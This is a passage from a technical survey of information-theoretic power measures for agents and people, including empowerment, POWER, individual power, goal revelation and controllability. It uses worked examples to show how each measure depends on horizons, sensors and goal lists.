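The ranking reverses at the lowest discount factor because the distant rooms then contribute little. Some side-effect penalties proposed in AI safety use this kind of reachability score.

Neither count works well when outcomes depend on chance. If every state the agent might reach counts in full, a lottery ticket adds being a millionaire to the total, however unlikely the agent is to win. A better measure has to include how likely the agent is to reach each state.

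### Goal-attainment capability and individual power

Heitzig and Potham build such a measure for people who share a world with an AI system. A goal g is a set of states in which the person would have what they want. Their goal-attainment capability C is 1 in any state that belongs to g, and 0 if the world has ended in a state that doesn't. In every other state,

C_g(s) = γ · E[C_g(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and γ is the person's discount factor. C is therefore the discounted probability that the person reaches the goal.

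Suppose someone wants a doctor's appointment and can phone on two days, each time with an 80% chance of success. With a discount factor of 0.9, their capability on the second day is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. On the first day it is 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.72) = 0.85. But capability is calculated from a model of what people with this goal would actually do, rather than the best they could do. If this person remembers to phone only half the time, their capability falls to 0.36 on the second day and 0.55 on the first.

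The calculation stops once the person reaches the goal, so whether they keep what they attained doesn't affect the result. Someone who gets a job and loses it the next day has fully attained the goal of having a job, while a reward function could give reward for every day of work.

Heitzig and Potham list six axioms for C. For example, capability must be zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal, and it must increase with the person's capability in the states that come next. The axioms leave two increasing functions undetermined. They chose the simplest functions that work, so the recursion was chosen partly for convenience.

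The next step combines the capabilities for all possible goals into individual power, measured in bits:

I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C_g(s)^ζ

Here ζ is a number greater than 1. If a person can attain any one of k goals with certainty and the others not at all, their power is log₂ k. The axioms determine this formula almost completely:

| Requirement | What it adds to the formula |
|---|---|
| Power rises continuously with each capability, treats all goals alike and independently, and ignores unreachable goals | A sum over goals of some increasing function of C |
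| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power | The function curves upwards |
| Multiplying all capabilities by the same factor never changes which of two states ranks higher | The function is C^ζ, with ζ greater than 1 |
| The powers a person has in two separate worlds add up | The logarithm |

The last requirement works like counting combinations. If you can choose any of three meals and, independently, any of four films, you have twelve possible evenings, and log₂ 12 = log₂ 3 + log₂ 4.

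The preference for reliable goals is more debatable. Suppose someone is at home, which satisfies one goal, and has a capability of 0.6 for reaching the library and 0.4 for reaching a clinic. With ζ = 2, their power is log₂(1 + 0.36 + 0.16) = 0.60 bits. If the capabilities change to 0.9 and 0.1, their power rises to 0.86 bits, although they can now rarely reach the clinic. The formula does not account for which goal matters more.

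Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2 because of a symmetry between the person and chance. The symmetry appears in a single choice with four possible outcomes, each of which is a goal, if we leave out discounting and the goal of staying put. If the person can pick any outcome with certainty, their power is 2 bits. If one outcome happens whatever they do, it is 0. If all four are equally likely whatever they do, it is log₂(4 × 1/16) = −2 bits, as far below zero as full control is above it. With ζ = 1, power in this last case would be 0, the same as when one outcome is certain. Negative values can't occur in the full model because every state must belong to at least one possible goal, so the person has always attained something.

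In this simple setting, Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as large as empowerment if the person is fully rational and the exponent is 1. With the worn switch, a person can leave the lamp unlit with certainty or light it half the time, so their individual power is log₂(1 + 0.5) = 0.58 bits, compared with a channel capacity of 0.32 bits. The inequality can fail for people who make mistakes, because mistakes reduce individual power but don't affect the channel capacity.

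The result still depends on the list of goals. If one ambition appears in twenty slightly different versions and another appears once, an AI system that uses the measure will mostly protect the first. Heitzig and Potham therefore describe an alternative in which every state is its own goal. In a tree-shaped world, where no two paths lead to the same state, power then follows the recursion

2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ · Σ Pr(s′)^ζ · 2^I(s′),

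where the sum runs over possible next states and Pr(s′) is the probability that the person gets to s′ when they aim for it. If they always succeed, 2^I is a discounted count of reachable states with γ^ζ as its discount factor. For a person with three next states, each of which leads to two more, the plain count is 10, or 3.3 bits. With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, the discounted count is 1 + 3 × 0.81 + 6 × 0.66 = 7.4, or 2.9 bits. Nobody has to write a list of goals for this version, but a modeller who splits one state into two still raises the score.

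## Do the measures agree about who has more power?

Suppose a person has two buttons, each meant to produce a different outcome, and neither outcome is the present state. The buttons may work perfectly, produce the wrong outcome one time in ten, or do no better than a coin toss.

| | Coin toss | 90% reliable | Sure control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0 bits | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| POWER, independent uniform rewards | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
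| Individual power, exponent 1, no discounting | 0 bits | 0.85 bits | 1 bit |

Empowerment here is 1 bit minus the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once you know which button the person pressed. That gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the coin toss, 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 for the 90% buttons and 1 − 0 = 1 for the fully reliable buttons. For POWER, the better of two uniform rewards averages 2/3 and the worse averages 1/3, so the coin toss gives 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.50 and the 90% buttons give 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.63. Individual power is found by adding the chances of getting each outcome when aiming for it, then taking the logarithm. The three values are log₂(0.5 + 0.5) = 0, log₂(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.85 and log₂(1 + 1) = 1.

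POWER starts at 0.50 instead of 0, so the raw figures are hard to compare. With the coin toss at the bottom of each scale and sure control at the top, the 90% buttons are 53% of the way up by empowerment, 80% by POWER and 85% by individual power.

These differences matter to an engineer who can improve only one of two devices, either from 50% to 60% reliability or from 90% to 100%. Empowerment rises by 0.03 bits with the first improvement and 0.47 bits with the second, so an engineer maximising empowerment would improve the more reliable device. One maximising individual power would improve the less reliable device, because that adds 0.26 bits rather than 0.15. POWER rises by 0.03 with either improvement.

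All three measures still rank the buttons in the same order. With the coin toss, the agent can only give each outcome a 50% chance. With the 90% buttons, it can set the chance anywhere from 10% to 90%, and with the perfect ones, anywhere from 0% to 100%. Each range contains the one before, so the measures have to agree on the order, as Oberman showed.

The order can change when neither set contains the other, as in the earlier comparison between two targets with perfect aim and three targets with 80% aim.

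| | Two targets, perfect aim | Three targets, 80% aim |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0.66 bits |
| POWER, independent uniform rewards | 0.667 | 0.675 |
| Individual power, exponent 1 | 1 bit | 1.26 bits |
| Individual power, exponent 2 | 1 bit | 0.94 bits |

Changing the exponent alone can reverse which agent has more individual power. Heitzig and Potham extend their inequality between individual power and empowerment to exponents above 1 by subtracting a penalty for unpredictability from empowerment. The penalty is (exponent − 1) times the uncertainty about the outcome given the action. The two sides of the inequality can differ widely. For the 90% buttons and an exponent of 2, individual power is 0.70 bits and the penalised empowerment is 0.06 bits.

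### Same destinations, different routes

Turner and colleagues argue that empowerment can miss control over what happens along the way. In a simplified version of their example, an agent walks through one of two rooms and then stays permanently in one of two gardens. In one building, each room leads only to its own garden, while in another, both rooms lead to both gardens. In both buildings, the agent can be in either of two places after any given number of steps, so its empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon.

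However, an agent that wants to see the left-hand room and end up in the right-hand garden can do so only in the second building. With uniform rewards and a discount factor of 0.5, POWER is 0.62 in the first building and 0.67 in the second. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment could be adjusted, perhaps by measuring the channel from actions to whole trajectories. Empowerment would then be 1 bit in the first building and 2 bits in the second.

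Counting trajectories makes empowerment sensitive to more kinds of control, but it doesn't measure whether anyone wants that control. Oberman objects that we can't infer from a loss of empowerment what people can still attain by their own standards.

### Goal revelation

In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connected empowerment to individual power through a third quantity, goal revelation. Imagine an observer who knows the N goals a person might have, considers them equally likely, and watches what happens over a fixed period. Goal revelation is how many bits the observer learns about the person's goal on average:

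Rev = I(G; ξ) = H(G) − H(G | ξ)

Here G is the goal and ξ is the trajectory, the sequence of world states starting from the present one. Revelation is at most log₂ N. It is 0 if the person would act the same way whatever their goal, and at most 1 bit if a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour.

The main theorem puts four quantities in order:

B ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ 𝔈

B is a floor calculated from individual power, I(A → ξ) is the directed information from the person's actions to the trajectory, and 𝔈 is closed-loop empowerment over the whole trajectory.

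Empowerment is at least as large as the directed information because it is a maximum over every way of acting, including the way this person acts when their goal is drawn at random. The gap can be large, since a person choosing among four goals needs only 2 bits, even when their empowerment is much higher.

**The directed information is at least as large as the revelation** because the goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this using Massey's result for channels with feedback, since people react to what happens and ordinary mutual information would not be enough. For example, suppose events are pure noise and a person nods if the first event matches their goal. The events alone reveal nothing about the goal, but someone who sees both the event and the nod can learn about it. Any excess of directed information over revelation comes from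 randomness in the person's actions that their goal doesn't explain, such as exploration.

**The revelation is at least the floor** because people who usually attain their goals give them away. An observer can guess that the person wanted whichever goal they attained, provided that no trajectory attains two goals. If I is individual power, this guess is wrong with probability at most e = 1 − 2^I/N. Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits how much uncertainty can remain when guesses are usually right, then gives

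B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. If e is above (N − 1)/N, the error rate of random guessing, B is 0.

With four goals, each attainable 90% of the time, individual power with exponent 1 is log₂ 3.6, or 1.85 bits. The error rate is at most 0.1, and B is 2 − 0.47 − 0.16 = 1.37 bits. Individual power is not part of the chain and can exceed empowerment, as it did for the 90% buttons. But when individual power is above 0, B rises with it, so raising people's ability to attain their goals raises the guaranteed minimum for the other three quantities.

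### Switches nobody needs

None of these inequalities holds in reverse. To show that high empowerment doesn't imply high revelation, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an environment that amounts to a hall with four rooms and a board of seven switches. Each of the person's possible goals is to enter a particular room, and they have three steps. A robot can either block the rooms and let the switches work, or open the rooms and freeze the switches.

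With working switches, the person can flip any of the seven or wait at each of the three steps, which gives 8³ = 512 trajectories, or 9 bits of empowerment. With open rooms, they can enter any of the four at any step or stay in the hall, which gives 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits. Over ten steps, the scores would be 30 bits and 5.4 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore block every room the person might want to enter.

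The person's goals have no effect on what happens while the rooms are blocked, so revelation is 0. With the rooms open, it is 2 bits, the maximum for four goals. The other measures can favour either arrangement, depending on what counts as a goal or earns a reward:

| | Working switches | Open rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Individual power, four rooms as goals | Minus infinity | 2 bits |
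| Individual power, every state as a goal | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |
| POWER, reward depends only on location | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| POWER, every state has its own reward | 0.99 | 0.83 |

The figures for individual power are calculated without discounting, and those for POWER are for a very patient person with independent uniform rewards. A state is a location plus the switch settings. The person can reach 64 states within three steps when the switches work, but only 5 when the rooms are open. Individual power and POWER therefore avoid the mistake only if the chosen goals or rewards leave out the switches.

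Information does guarantee some reward when every state is equally likely to matter, as in the theorem of Ji and colleagues. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) had already proved that a person's effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the square of their average reward. The proof assumes that rewards are spread uniformly over all states, that the person can eventually reach any state, and that the horizon is long enough.

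Song and colleagues found that the measures agreed under similar conditions. In their grid world, they picked each goal at random from the free squares. As they added boxes to the grid, or disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the language model agents' effective empowerment fell relative to its theoretical maximum, and so did their average reward.

### Scrambled controls

High revelation doesn't guarantee attainment either. Suppose a drinks machine has one button for tea and one for coffee. It works 90% of the time and otherwise gives nothing. An observer who sees a drink learns which one the person wanted, which is 1 bit of information, and learns nothing when the machine fails. Revelation is therefore 0.9 bits, and the floor B is 0.53 bits.

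If someone swaps the wires, everyone gets the wrong drink or nothing. An observer who knows about the swap can still identify a person's goal 90% of the time, so revelation stays at 0.9 bits. Empowerment also stays at 0.9 bits. But individual power falls to minus infinity and the floor falls to 0, because nobody gets the drink they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that no function of revelation can guarantee any level of attainment, because swapping the goals leaves revelation unchanged.

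The example assumes that people keep pressing the button labeled with the drink they want. Someone who noticed the swap could press the other button and get that drink 90% of the time again. Whether a scrambled interface disempowers people therefore depends on how easily they can learn it.

Reddy, Levine and Dragan had noticed the same problem with keyboards in *First Contact* (2022). Randomly rearranging the keys doesn't change the information from keypress to typed character, but it makes typing much harder. They assumed that people give more erratic commands through an unintuitive interface, so they added the mutual information between the current state and the person's command, which falls when people respond erratically to the same situation.

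Reddy and colleagues tested this score with 12 people using a mouse that moved the cursor at an angle to the hand. An algorithm adjusted the angle to maximise the score and tended to settle on either a normal mouse or one that reversed every movement. People learned the reversed mouse easily, and the score had a rank correlation of 0.87 with how close they kept the cursor to its target. The added term thus helped find a mapping people could learn, although it didn't favour the normal one.

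The link was weaker in recordings of people typing by eye gaze, controlling a simulated robot arm or playing a video game, where the average correlation was 0.43. In one set of recordings, the correlation was strongly negative when the score covered only the next step. An assistant prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, which reduced the player's immediate influence but kept the game going long enough for later commands to matter.

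Individual power registers a harmful swap without any assumption about erratic commands, but it needs a model of what people would do for goals they may not have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive another floor for revelation from records of how people use a system. It requires two figures: how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, P, and the average fraction of all candidate goals that a session satisfies, q. Revelation is at least

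P log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − q)).

If people attain their goal in 80% of sessions (P = 0.8) and an average session satisfies 2 of 10 possible goals (q = 0.2), the formula gives 1.2 bits. Goals may overlap, but someone has to record which goal each person was pursuing. With the same q, the formula gives 0.32 bits if people never attain their goal, because consistent failure is informative too. Anyone using it as a monitor must therefore also check that P is greater than q.

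### How often do the measures agree?

Examples designed to make the measures disagree don't show how often they do, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 states, in 1,000 environments of 50 states each. In every state, a person had one choice among eight actions, each of which led to five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Each outcome was a possible goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve their goal.

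The average state had 0.59 bits of empowerment, 0.50 bits of revelation and a floor of 0.27 bits. Most of the uncertainty about the goal remained because outcomes were noisy. In a third of states, two goals also had the same best action, so no observer could have told them apart.

The team compared rankings within each environment using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

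| | Rank correlation | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
| Revelation and floor | 0.62 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and floor | 0.58 | Not reported |

The floor and individual power rank the states in the same order here, so the last row compares the two established measures. Their correlation of 0.58 means they put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order.

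Two unrelated rankings of 50 states would share a best state only 2% of the time, so the agreement that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe as close to a coin flip is far above chance. Near misses were also common. The state with the highest floor was, on average, at the 96th percentile for revelation. But the measures agreed less in larger environments. The correlation between revelation and the floor fell from 0.69 with 4 actions and 3 outcomes to 0.56 with 12 actions and 8 outcomes.

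The set-up favours agreement. Every outcome is a goal, so no useless switches inflate empowerment. Nobody scrambles the controls, and the simulated person never makes a mistake. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that adding useless switches or scrambling the controls could drive the corresponding agreement to zero.

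## How far do the measures depend on how the world is described?

Whether a switch is useless depends on what people want, which a model of the world includes only if the modeller adds it. The modeller also decides how far ahead to look, which variables count as outcomes and how finely to divide them. Each of these decisions can change the same agent's score in the same world, and some can reverse the ranking of two situations.

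### The horizon

An agent in a corridor of five cells can move left, stay or move right at each step, and walking into an end wall leaves it where it was. From the middle, it can reach all five cells in two steps, which gives log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of empowerment. From either end it can reach only three, which gives log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. In four steps it can reach all five cells from any starting point, so every cell scores 2.32 bits and an agent seeking empowerment has no reason to move.

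Salge, Glackin and Polani describe the same effect in a maze of 100 squares, where every square has an empowerment of about 6.6 bits at a horizon of 100 steps. They call it the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do everything from everywhere finds no place better than any other. A very short horizon also hides differences. At a horizon of one step, an agent in the middle of a room with walls one step away scores the same as one in an open field.

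The discount factor has a similar effect when it sets the horizon. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues divided a grid in two with a wall that had an opening in one corner. Empowerment was highest in the middle of each half with a discount factor of 0.5, but highest at the opening with 0.95, so an agent seeking empowerment would go to a different place in the same grid.

### The sensor

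Suppose the agent also carries a dial with 1,000 settings, which it can turn to any setting as it moves. If the sensor reading includes the dial, each reachable cell counts as 1,000 outcomes. This adds log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits, to the empowerment of every cell, whether or not anyone cares about the dial. Someone protecting this agent's empowerment would rather chain it to the spot, which removes at most 2.32 bits, than break the dial, which removes 9.97.

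A dial fixed to the left-hand wall changes the ranking of the cells, but one the agent carries does not. Suppose the agent can turn the fixed dial only from the left-hand cell, and that turning it takes one step.

| Empowerment in bits | Left end | Second cell | Middle | Fourth cell | Right end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, position only | 1.58 | 2 | 2.32 | 2 | 1.58 |
| Four steps, position only | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
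| Two steps, position and fixed dial | 10.97 | 9.97 | 2.32 | 2 | 1.58 |

From the left end, the agent can reach 2,000 outcomes by turning the dial and then staying or stepping right, and one more by walking two cells to the right. With 2,001 outcomes, the left end is now the best place in the corridor instead of the worst.

More detail in the sensor never lowers empowerment, because an agent can always ignore the extra detail. Maximising empowerment is therefore not a good way to choose a sensor. When Klyubin and colleagues used simulated evolution to find the sensors that gave an agent the most empowerment, they had to apply a small penalty for each sensor. Too much detail also makes different places score the same. If the corridor agent could sense every move it had made, each of the nine two-step sequences would count as a separate outcome, and every cell would score 3.17 bits.

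### Resolution in continuous worlds

Suppose an agent can move to any point on a one-metre track, and its sensor reports the exact position. The agent could then encode a message in the decimal digits of its position. Each extra digit carries about 3.32 bits and the number of digits is unlimited, so empowerment is infinite.

The formula for mutual information gives the same result. A position spread evenly over an interval of width w has a continuous entropy of log₂ w. On a track of width 1 with a small error of width w, the mutual information is therefore about log₂ 1 − log₂ w. Each halving of the error adds one bit, so the mutual information grows without limit as the error shrinks.

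Real sensors always have some error, so real empowerment is finite. In a simulation, someone has to choose the error or divide positions into bins, and bins can create differences in empowerment that the world doesn't contain. In an example from Salge, Glackin and Polani, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2 and its position is rounded to the nearest whole number. At 1.5 it can end up in bin 1 or bin 2, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. At 1.0 all its moves end in bin 1, so it has none. Rounding down reverses the ranking, since the boundary then lies at 1.0. Unless the agent's sensor really rounds in one of these ways, the difference comes entirely from the bins.

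Adding bell-curve noise removes the sharp boundaries but assumes a scale on which outcomes are similar. If the noise is one centimetre in position and one degree in angle, the modeller has decided that a centimetre is as easy to notice as a degree. Noise alone also fails to keep empowerment finite if actions can be arbitrarily strong, because the agent can space its outcomes far enough apart to drown the noise. The Gaussian method that Salge, Glackin and Polani describe therefore limits the average strength of the actions, P, and divides it among independent directions of control:

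C = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢPᵢ)

Here the gain gᵢ is how strongly actions affect direction i, and the shares Pᵢ add up to at most P. If one state has a single direction with a gain of 4 and another has two directions with a gain of 2 each, the first state scores higher when P = 1 (1.16 bits versus 1), but the second scores higher when P = 10 (3.46 bits versus 2.68).

Such a reversal occurred with a simulated pendulum. With a weak motor, the controller swung the pendulum up and balanced it. When the limit on the motor's strength was higher, the controller left the pendulum hanging, because a strong motor could reach all the relevant states from there. The limit describes something physical, so one could in principle measure it. However, Salge, Glackin and Polani chose its mathematical form to make the calculation tractable, and they note that a robot arm is more likely to have fixed upper and lower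 limits.

### Rewards and goals

Measures of attainment need a distribution of rewards or a list of goals, though they don't depend on a sensor in this way. One example is the average best value, here for an agent that has two steps to reach the best cell it can and then stays there. If each cell has an independent uniform reward between 0 and 1, the middle scores 5/6 (0.83) and the ends score 3/4 (0.75). If each combination of cell and carried-dial setting has its own reward instead, the scores become 0.9998 and 0.9997. The agent can now find an excellent combination from anywhere, so its position hardly affects the score.

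The guarantee that Ji and colleagues prove for adapting to new tasks corrects for splitting states. In their example, two states each have a random reward with variance 2. Splitting each state into two halves where the agent spends equal time cuts the variance of its average reward by half, because the random rewards of the halves partly cancel. Doubling the variance of each half's reward to 4 restores the original variance of the average.

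This correction requires a reference weight for each state, and the variance of a state's reward is 1 divided by that weight. Suppose there are two states, and someone splits the first in two and gives all three states equal weight. The reward for spending all one's time in the original first state now has a variance of 1.5, against 3 for the second. To keep the two variances equal, the modeller must give each half a quarter of the weight and the second state a half, which requires knowing that the two halves were originally one state.

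Heitzig and Potham's individual power has the same problem with how goals are listed. Suppose someone can certainly get to a library and sit at any of its 20 desks. If the list has one goal for the library, being inside it, the library contributes log₂ 1, or 0 bits. If the list has a separate goal for each desk, the library contributes log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. Now suppose an AI system has to close either the library or a clinic that is listed as one goal. It would be indifferent under the first list and would close the clinic under the second.

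Merging the desks into one goal isn't always right either. If each desk is a separate goal and a librarian assigns desks at random, each goal has a capability of 1/20. With Heitzig and Potham's suggested exponent of 2, the total is log₂(20 × 1/400), or −4.3 bits. This total would be different if the person could choose a desk, whereas one merged goal gives 0 bits in both cases.

Heitzig and Potham require the formula to treat all goals alike, so a modeller can't give each desk a twentieth of the weight. The list of goals therefore determines how much the library counts.

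### Choosing variables or learning them

The most direct remedy is for the designer to choose which variables count. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues did this to stop agents gaining empowerment from "controllable but meaningless variables". For their four-legged robot, they scored skills only by the ball's position, but the robot's policy still received all the information it needed to walk. In Crafter they counted only the inventory, partly because control over health would include a skill for losing it. Such choices work when the designer already knows which effects are worth having, but relying on that knowledge removes much of the appeal of a measure that needs no task.

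The agent could also learn which features matter for control. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) divides the features of a world into three kinds. In the corridor, the agent can control its position. It can't control a gate that opens and shuts on a timer, but the gate affects where the agent can go. A lamp that flickers at random is neither controllable nor relevant to control.

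Bastankhah and colleagues train a classifier to identify a skill from the states where it starts and ends. The classifier learns one representation of the start state, which captures what the agent can do next, and another of the end state, which captures how the agent got there. The flickering lamp is irrelevant to both. The researchers prove that at least one set of skills with maximum empowerment does not depend on such features. The two representations don't depend on them either, provided that the classifier keeps only information that helps it identify skills and the agent's behaviour depends on the state no more than necessary.

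To test this, they added random, uncontrollable variables to a maze, a four-legged robot and a simulated kitchen seen through a camera. The learned representations varied about a thousand times more with the real state than with the added noise. Agents later trained on ordinary rewards also did better with these representations than with the raw, noisy observations.

Dropping relevant features is a greater risk. If chance determines whether a door is locked or open, a representation of how the agent arrived is the same in both cases, although the agent has more options when the door is open. Bastankhah and colleagues show that the two representations together can still miss features relevant to control. They prove that the representation of the end state keeps all of these features if they change without randomness and any two of their possible values can be reached from some common starting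 point in the same fixed number of steps. The theory also assumes that the agent observes the whole state.

A representation that keeps everything relevant to control must still distinguish all 1,000 settings of the dial, because the agent can control them. The lamp never added anything to exact empowerment, since the agent can't influence it. Learning from control therefore makes empowerment easier to estimate in a noisy world, but it can't determine which kinds of control are worth having.

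### Representational empowerment

Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, proposed turning the measure inwards, so that it describes an agent's control over its own knowledge. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, developed this idea into a way of choosing what to represent. An agent can edit its model of the world by adding, removing or refining elements, such as a variable or a rule. Representational empowerment is the capacity of the channel from these edits to its later representations:

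R(z) = max over p(u) of I(U; Z_T | z)

Here z is the current representation, U is a sequence of edits, and Z_T is the representation after T edits. The original quantity would reward an agent for being able to write the same model in many ways. Dai and colleagues therefore replace Z_T with a record of which goals the agent achieves when it plans with the model and acts on the plan. If four edits lead to four different models, the original quantity is 2 bits. If those models produce only two different records, the adjusted quantity is 1 bit.

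When there are too many possible edits to list, they score each candidate element by testing it on a sample of goals, called probe goals:

V = q · Σ (success rate with the element − success rate without it) − λc

The sum runs over sampled goals that the agent can't yet achieve but might achieve with the element. Here q is the estimated chance that the element is valid, c is the penalty for keeping it, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Suppose q is 0.9 and λc is 0.2. A variable for a key that raises success on two goals from 0 to 0.8 each scores 0.9 × 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.24, so the agent keeps it. A variable for the dial, which doesn't help with any goal, scores −0.2, so the agent drops it.

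Dai and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated task in which agents worked out how flasks affected one another. Agents could take coarse readings with two possible values, fine readings with eight, or medium readings in between. Ordinary empowerment scored fine readings highest however noisy they were, because the score grew with the number of values. Agents using representational empowerment chose medium readings 63% of the time when those were the most reliable, and fine readings 97% of the time when those were the most reliable. When coarse readings were the most reliable, the agents still chose fine readings 91% of the time, because 1,000 trials let them average out the noise. With only 20 trials, they chose coarse readings 59% of the time.

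In a similar task, 70 people chose medium-detail readings most often, and representational empowerment predicted their choices better than ordinary empowerment or information gain did. People who used these readings more also achieved more goals, but the correlation was weak (0.24).

Representational empowerment can thus favour less detail, which ordinary empowerment never does. But it needs candidate elements, costs and, above all, probe goals. In one grid-world test, the agent had to put certain objects next to each other. A language model had proposed the probe goals, and none involved a relation between two objects, so the concept "next to" could not earn a score on any of them. The agent and every other method succeeded less than 15% of the time. Probe goals can also make a detail worth representing, as a goal of turning the dial to 417 would do for the dial.

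### Taking goals from human data

Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the list of possible goals from what large language models have learned about human goals in general. An AI system would then need no data about what a particular person wants. Human data could show that people care about reaching libraries and clinics but rarely about dial settings, something that can't be inferred from the transition probabilities.

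This assumes that the training data cover the goals of people who write little or want unusual things. Someone must also decide when two descriptions refer to the same goal. Two phrases for exactly the same set of states count once, but "a desk by the window" and "a desk near the window" may count twice. The number of variants in the data could depend more on how much people write about a goal than on how much it matters to them. The proposed alternative of treating every state as a goal needs no list of goals, but in the corridor with a carried dial it produces 5,000 goals, nearly all of which differ only in the dial's setting.

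### Can any measure avoid the choice?

No measure computed only from actions and transition probabilities can distinguish trivial control from important control. Suppose two dials work identically, but one sets the dose of a patient's medicine and the other changes a number on an unused screen. Swapping their labels leaves the mathematical model unchanged, so the measure must assign the same loss of power to breaking either dial. It can distinguish them only if a reward, a goal, a weight or a restricted sensor is added.

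A robot's hardware can determine part of the description, because its sensors have a definite resolution and its motors a definite strength. Given a time horizon, these are enough to calculate how much control the robot has over its own sensor readings. The hardware doesn't determine which horizon to use, or which readings matter to anyone else.

Oberman's comparison of whole sets of futures needs the fewest choices. At a horizon of two steps, the middle of the plain corridor is at least as good as either end for every goal that depends on the final cell, because the agent can reach all the same cells and more. Merging cells can make the two sets equal but can never put the end ahead. But adding detail can make the positions impossible to rank this way. If the dial is mounted on the left-hand wall, the agent can reach settings from the left end that it can't reach in time from the middle,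 and cells from the middle that it can't reach from the left end. Neither set contains the other, so ranking them requires someone to decide how much the dial matters.

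## How is empowerment related to controllability, predictive information and free energy?

In 1960, 45 years before empowerment was introduced, Rudolf Kálmán defined a system as controllable if its inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. A system is observable if engineers can work out its starting state from its sensor readings over time. Both are yes-or-no properties, and engineers can check them with a short calculation when the system is linear, meaning that its next state is a weighted sum of its present state and its inputs.

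Suppose a cart is on a frictionless rail. At each step, its position changes by its velocity, and then a push from a motor can change its velocity by any amount. The cart is controllable because two pushes can take it from rest at 0 to any position and velocity. For example, a push of 3 followed by one of −3 brings it to rest at 3. The cart is also observable if a sensor measures its position, because the difference between consecutive readings is its velocity. If the sensor measures only velocity, the cart isn't observable, because the readings are the same wherever it started.

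A motor with a tenth of the strength passes the same test, so controllability doesn't show how hard the cart is to move. Engineers measure that with the controllability Gramian. If the state changes as x′ = Ax + Bu, the Gramian over T steps is

W = Σ AᵏBBᵀ(Aᵀ)ᵏ, for k from 0 to T − 1.

For the cart and two steps, W is a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). The system is controllable if W has full rank, which means that the inputs can move the state in every direction. The least effort (the sum of the squared pushes) needed to take the cart from rest at 0 to a state z is zᵀW⁻¹z. Coming to rest at 3 takes an effort of 3² + 3² = 18, or 1,800 with the weaker motor. The eigenvalues of W, 2.62 and 0.38, show how easily the cart moves in two independent directions. Ending up ahead and rolling back takes more effort than ending up ahead and moving forwards.

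### From effort to bits

Empowerment also takes noise into account. Suppose a drone shifts itself by an amount a, and gusts add a random error with variance N. The mutual information is the entropy of the final position minus the entropy that remains once a is known, which is just the entropy of the gusts. If they follow a bell curve, that is ½ log₂(2πeN). The variance of the drone's own shifts, called its power, can be at most P, so the final position has a variance of at most P + N. For a given variance, the bell curve has the most entropy, so the drone does best to draw its shifts from one too. Subtracting the two entropies gives

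𝔈 = ½ log₂(1 + P/N).

A signal-to-noise power ratio of 3 gives ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit, a ratio of 15 gives ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits, and a ratio of 63 gives 3 bits. Each further bit requires roughly four times as much signal power.

With several dimensions, the agent has to divide its power among independent directions, each with its own gain g. For the cart, if the sensor measures position and velocity, each with error variance 1, the gains are the eigenvalues of the Gramian. The best division follows a rule called water-filling. It works like pouring an amount of water equal to the total power into a tank whose floor has a step at height 1/g for each direction. The depth of the water over each step is that direction's share of the power.

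The cart's steps are at heights 0.38 and 2.62. With a power of 1, all the water stays over the lower step, and empowerment is ½ log₂(1 + 1/0.38) = 0.93 bits. With a power of 10, the water rises to 6.5, the two directions get 6.12 and 3.88 of the power, and empowerment is 2.70 bits. Putting all the power into the easy direction would give 2.38 bits.

Empowerment depends on the sensor in a different way than observability does. With the same power of 10, the cart's empowerment is 2.20 bits with a sensor that shows only velocity and 1.73 bits with one that shows only position, although only the position sensor makes the cart observable. Empowerment measures how much the actions affect the final reading, whereas observability depends on what a series of readings reveals about the starting state.

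Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, combined the Gramian with water-filling for continuous-time systems. They found that empowerment need not grow without limit as the control signal gets longer, because in many systems the effects of old inputs fade. Suppose a system loses half of its displacement at every step, and the agent has a fixed total power three times that of the sensor noise. Its empowerment is 1 bit with one step and 1.12 bits with two, and it never exceeds 1.16 bits however many steps there are. Such a system has a natural horizon, so the modeller does not have to choose one.

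### What changes in a nonlinear system

In a linear system with the same Gaussian noise everywhere, an action has the same effect in every state, so every state has the same empowerment. An agent that seeks empowerment then has no reason to move. Empowerment becomes a useful guide to behaviour when the effect of an action depends on the state.

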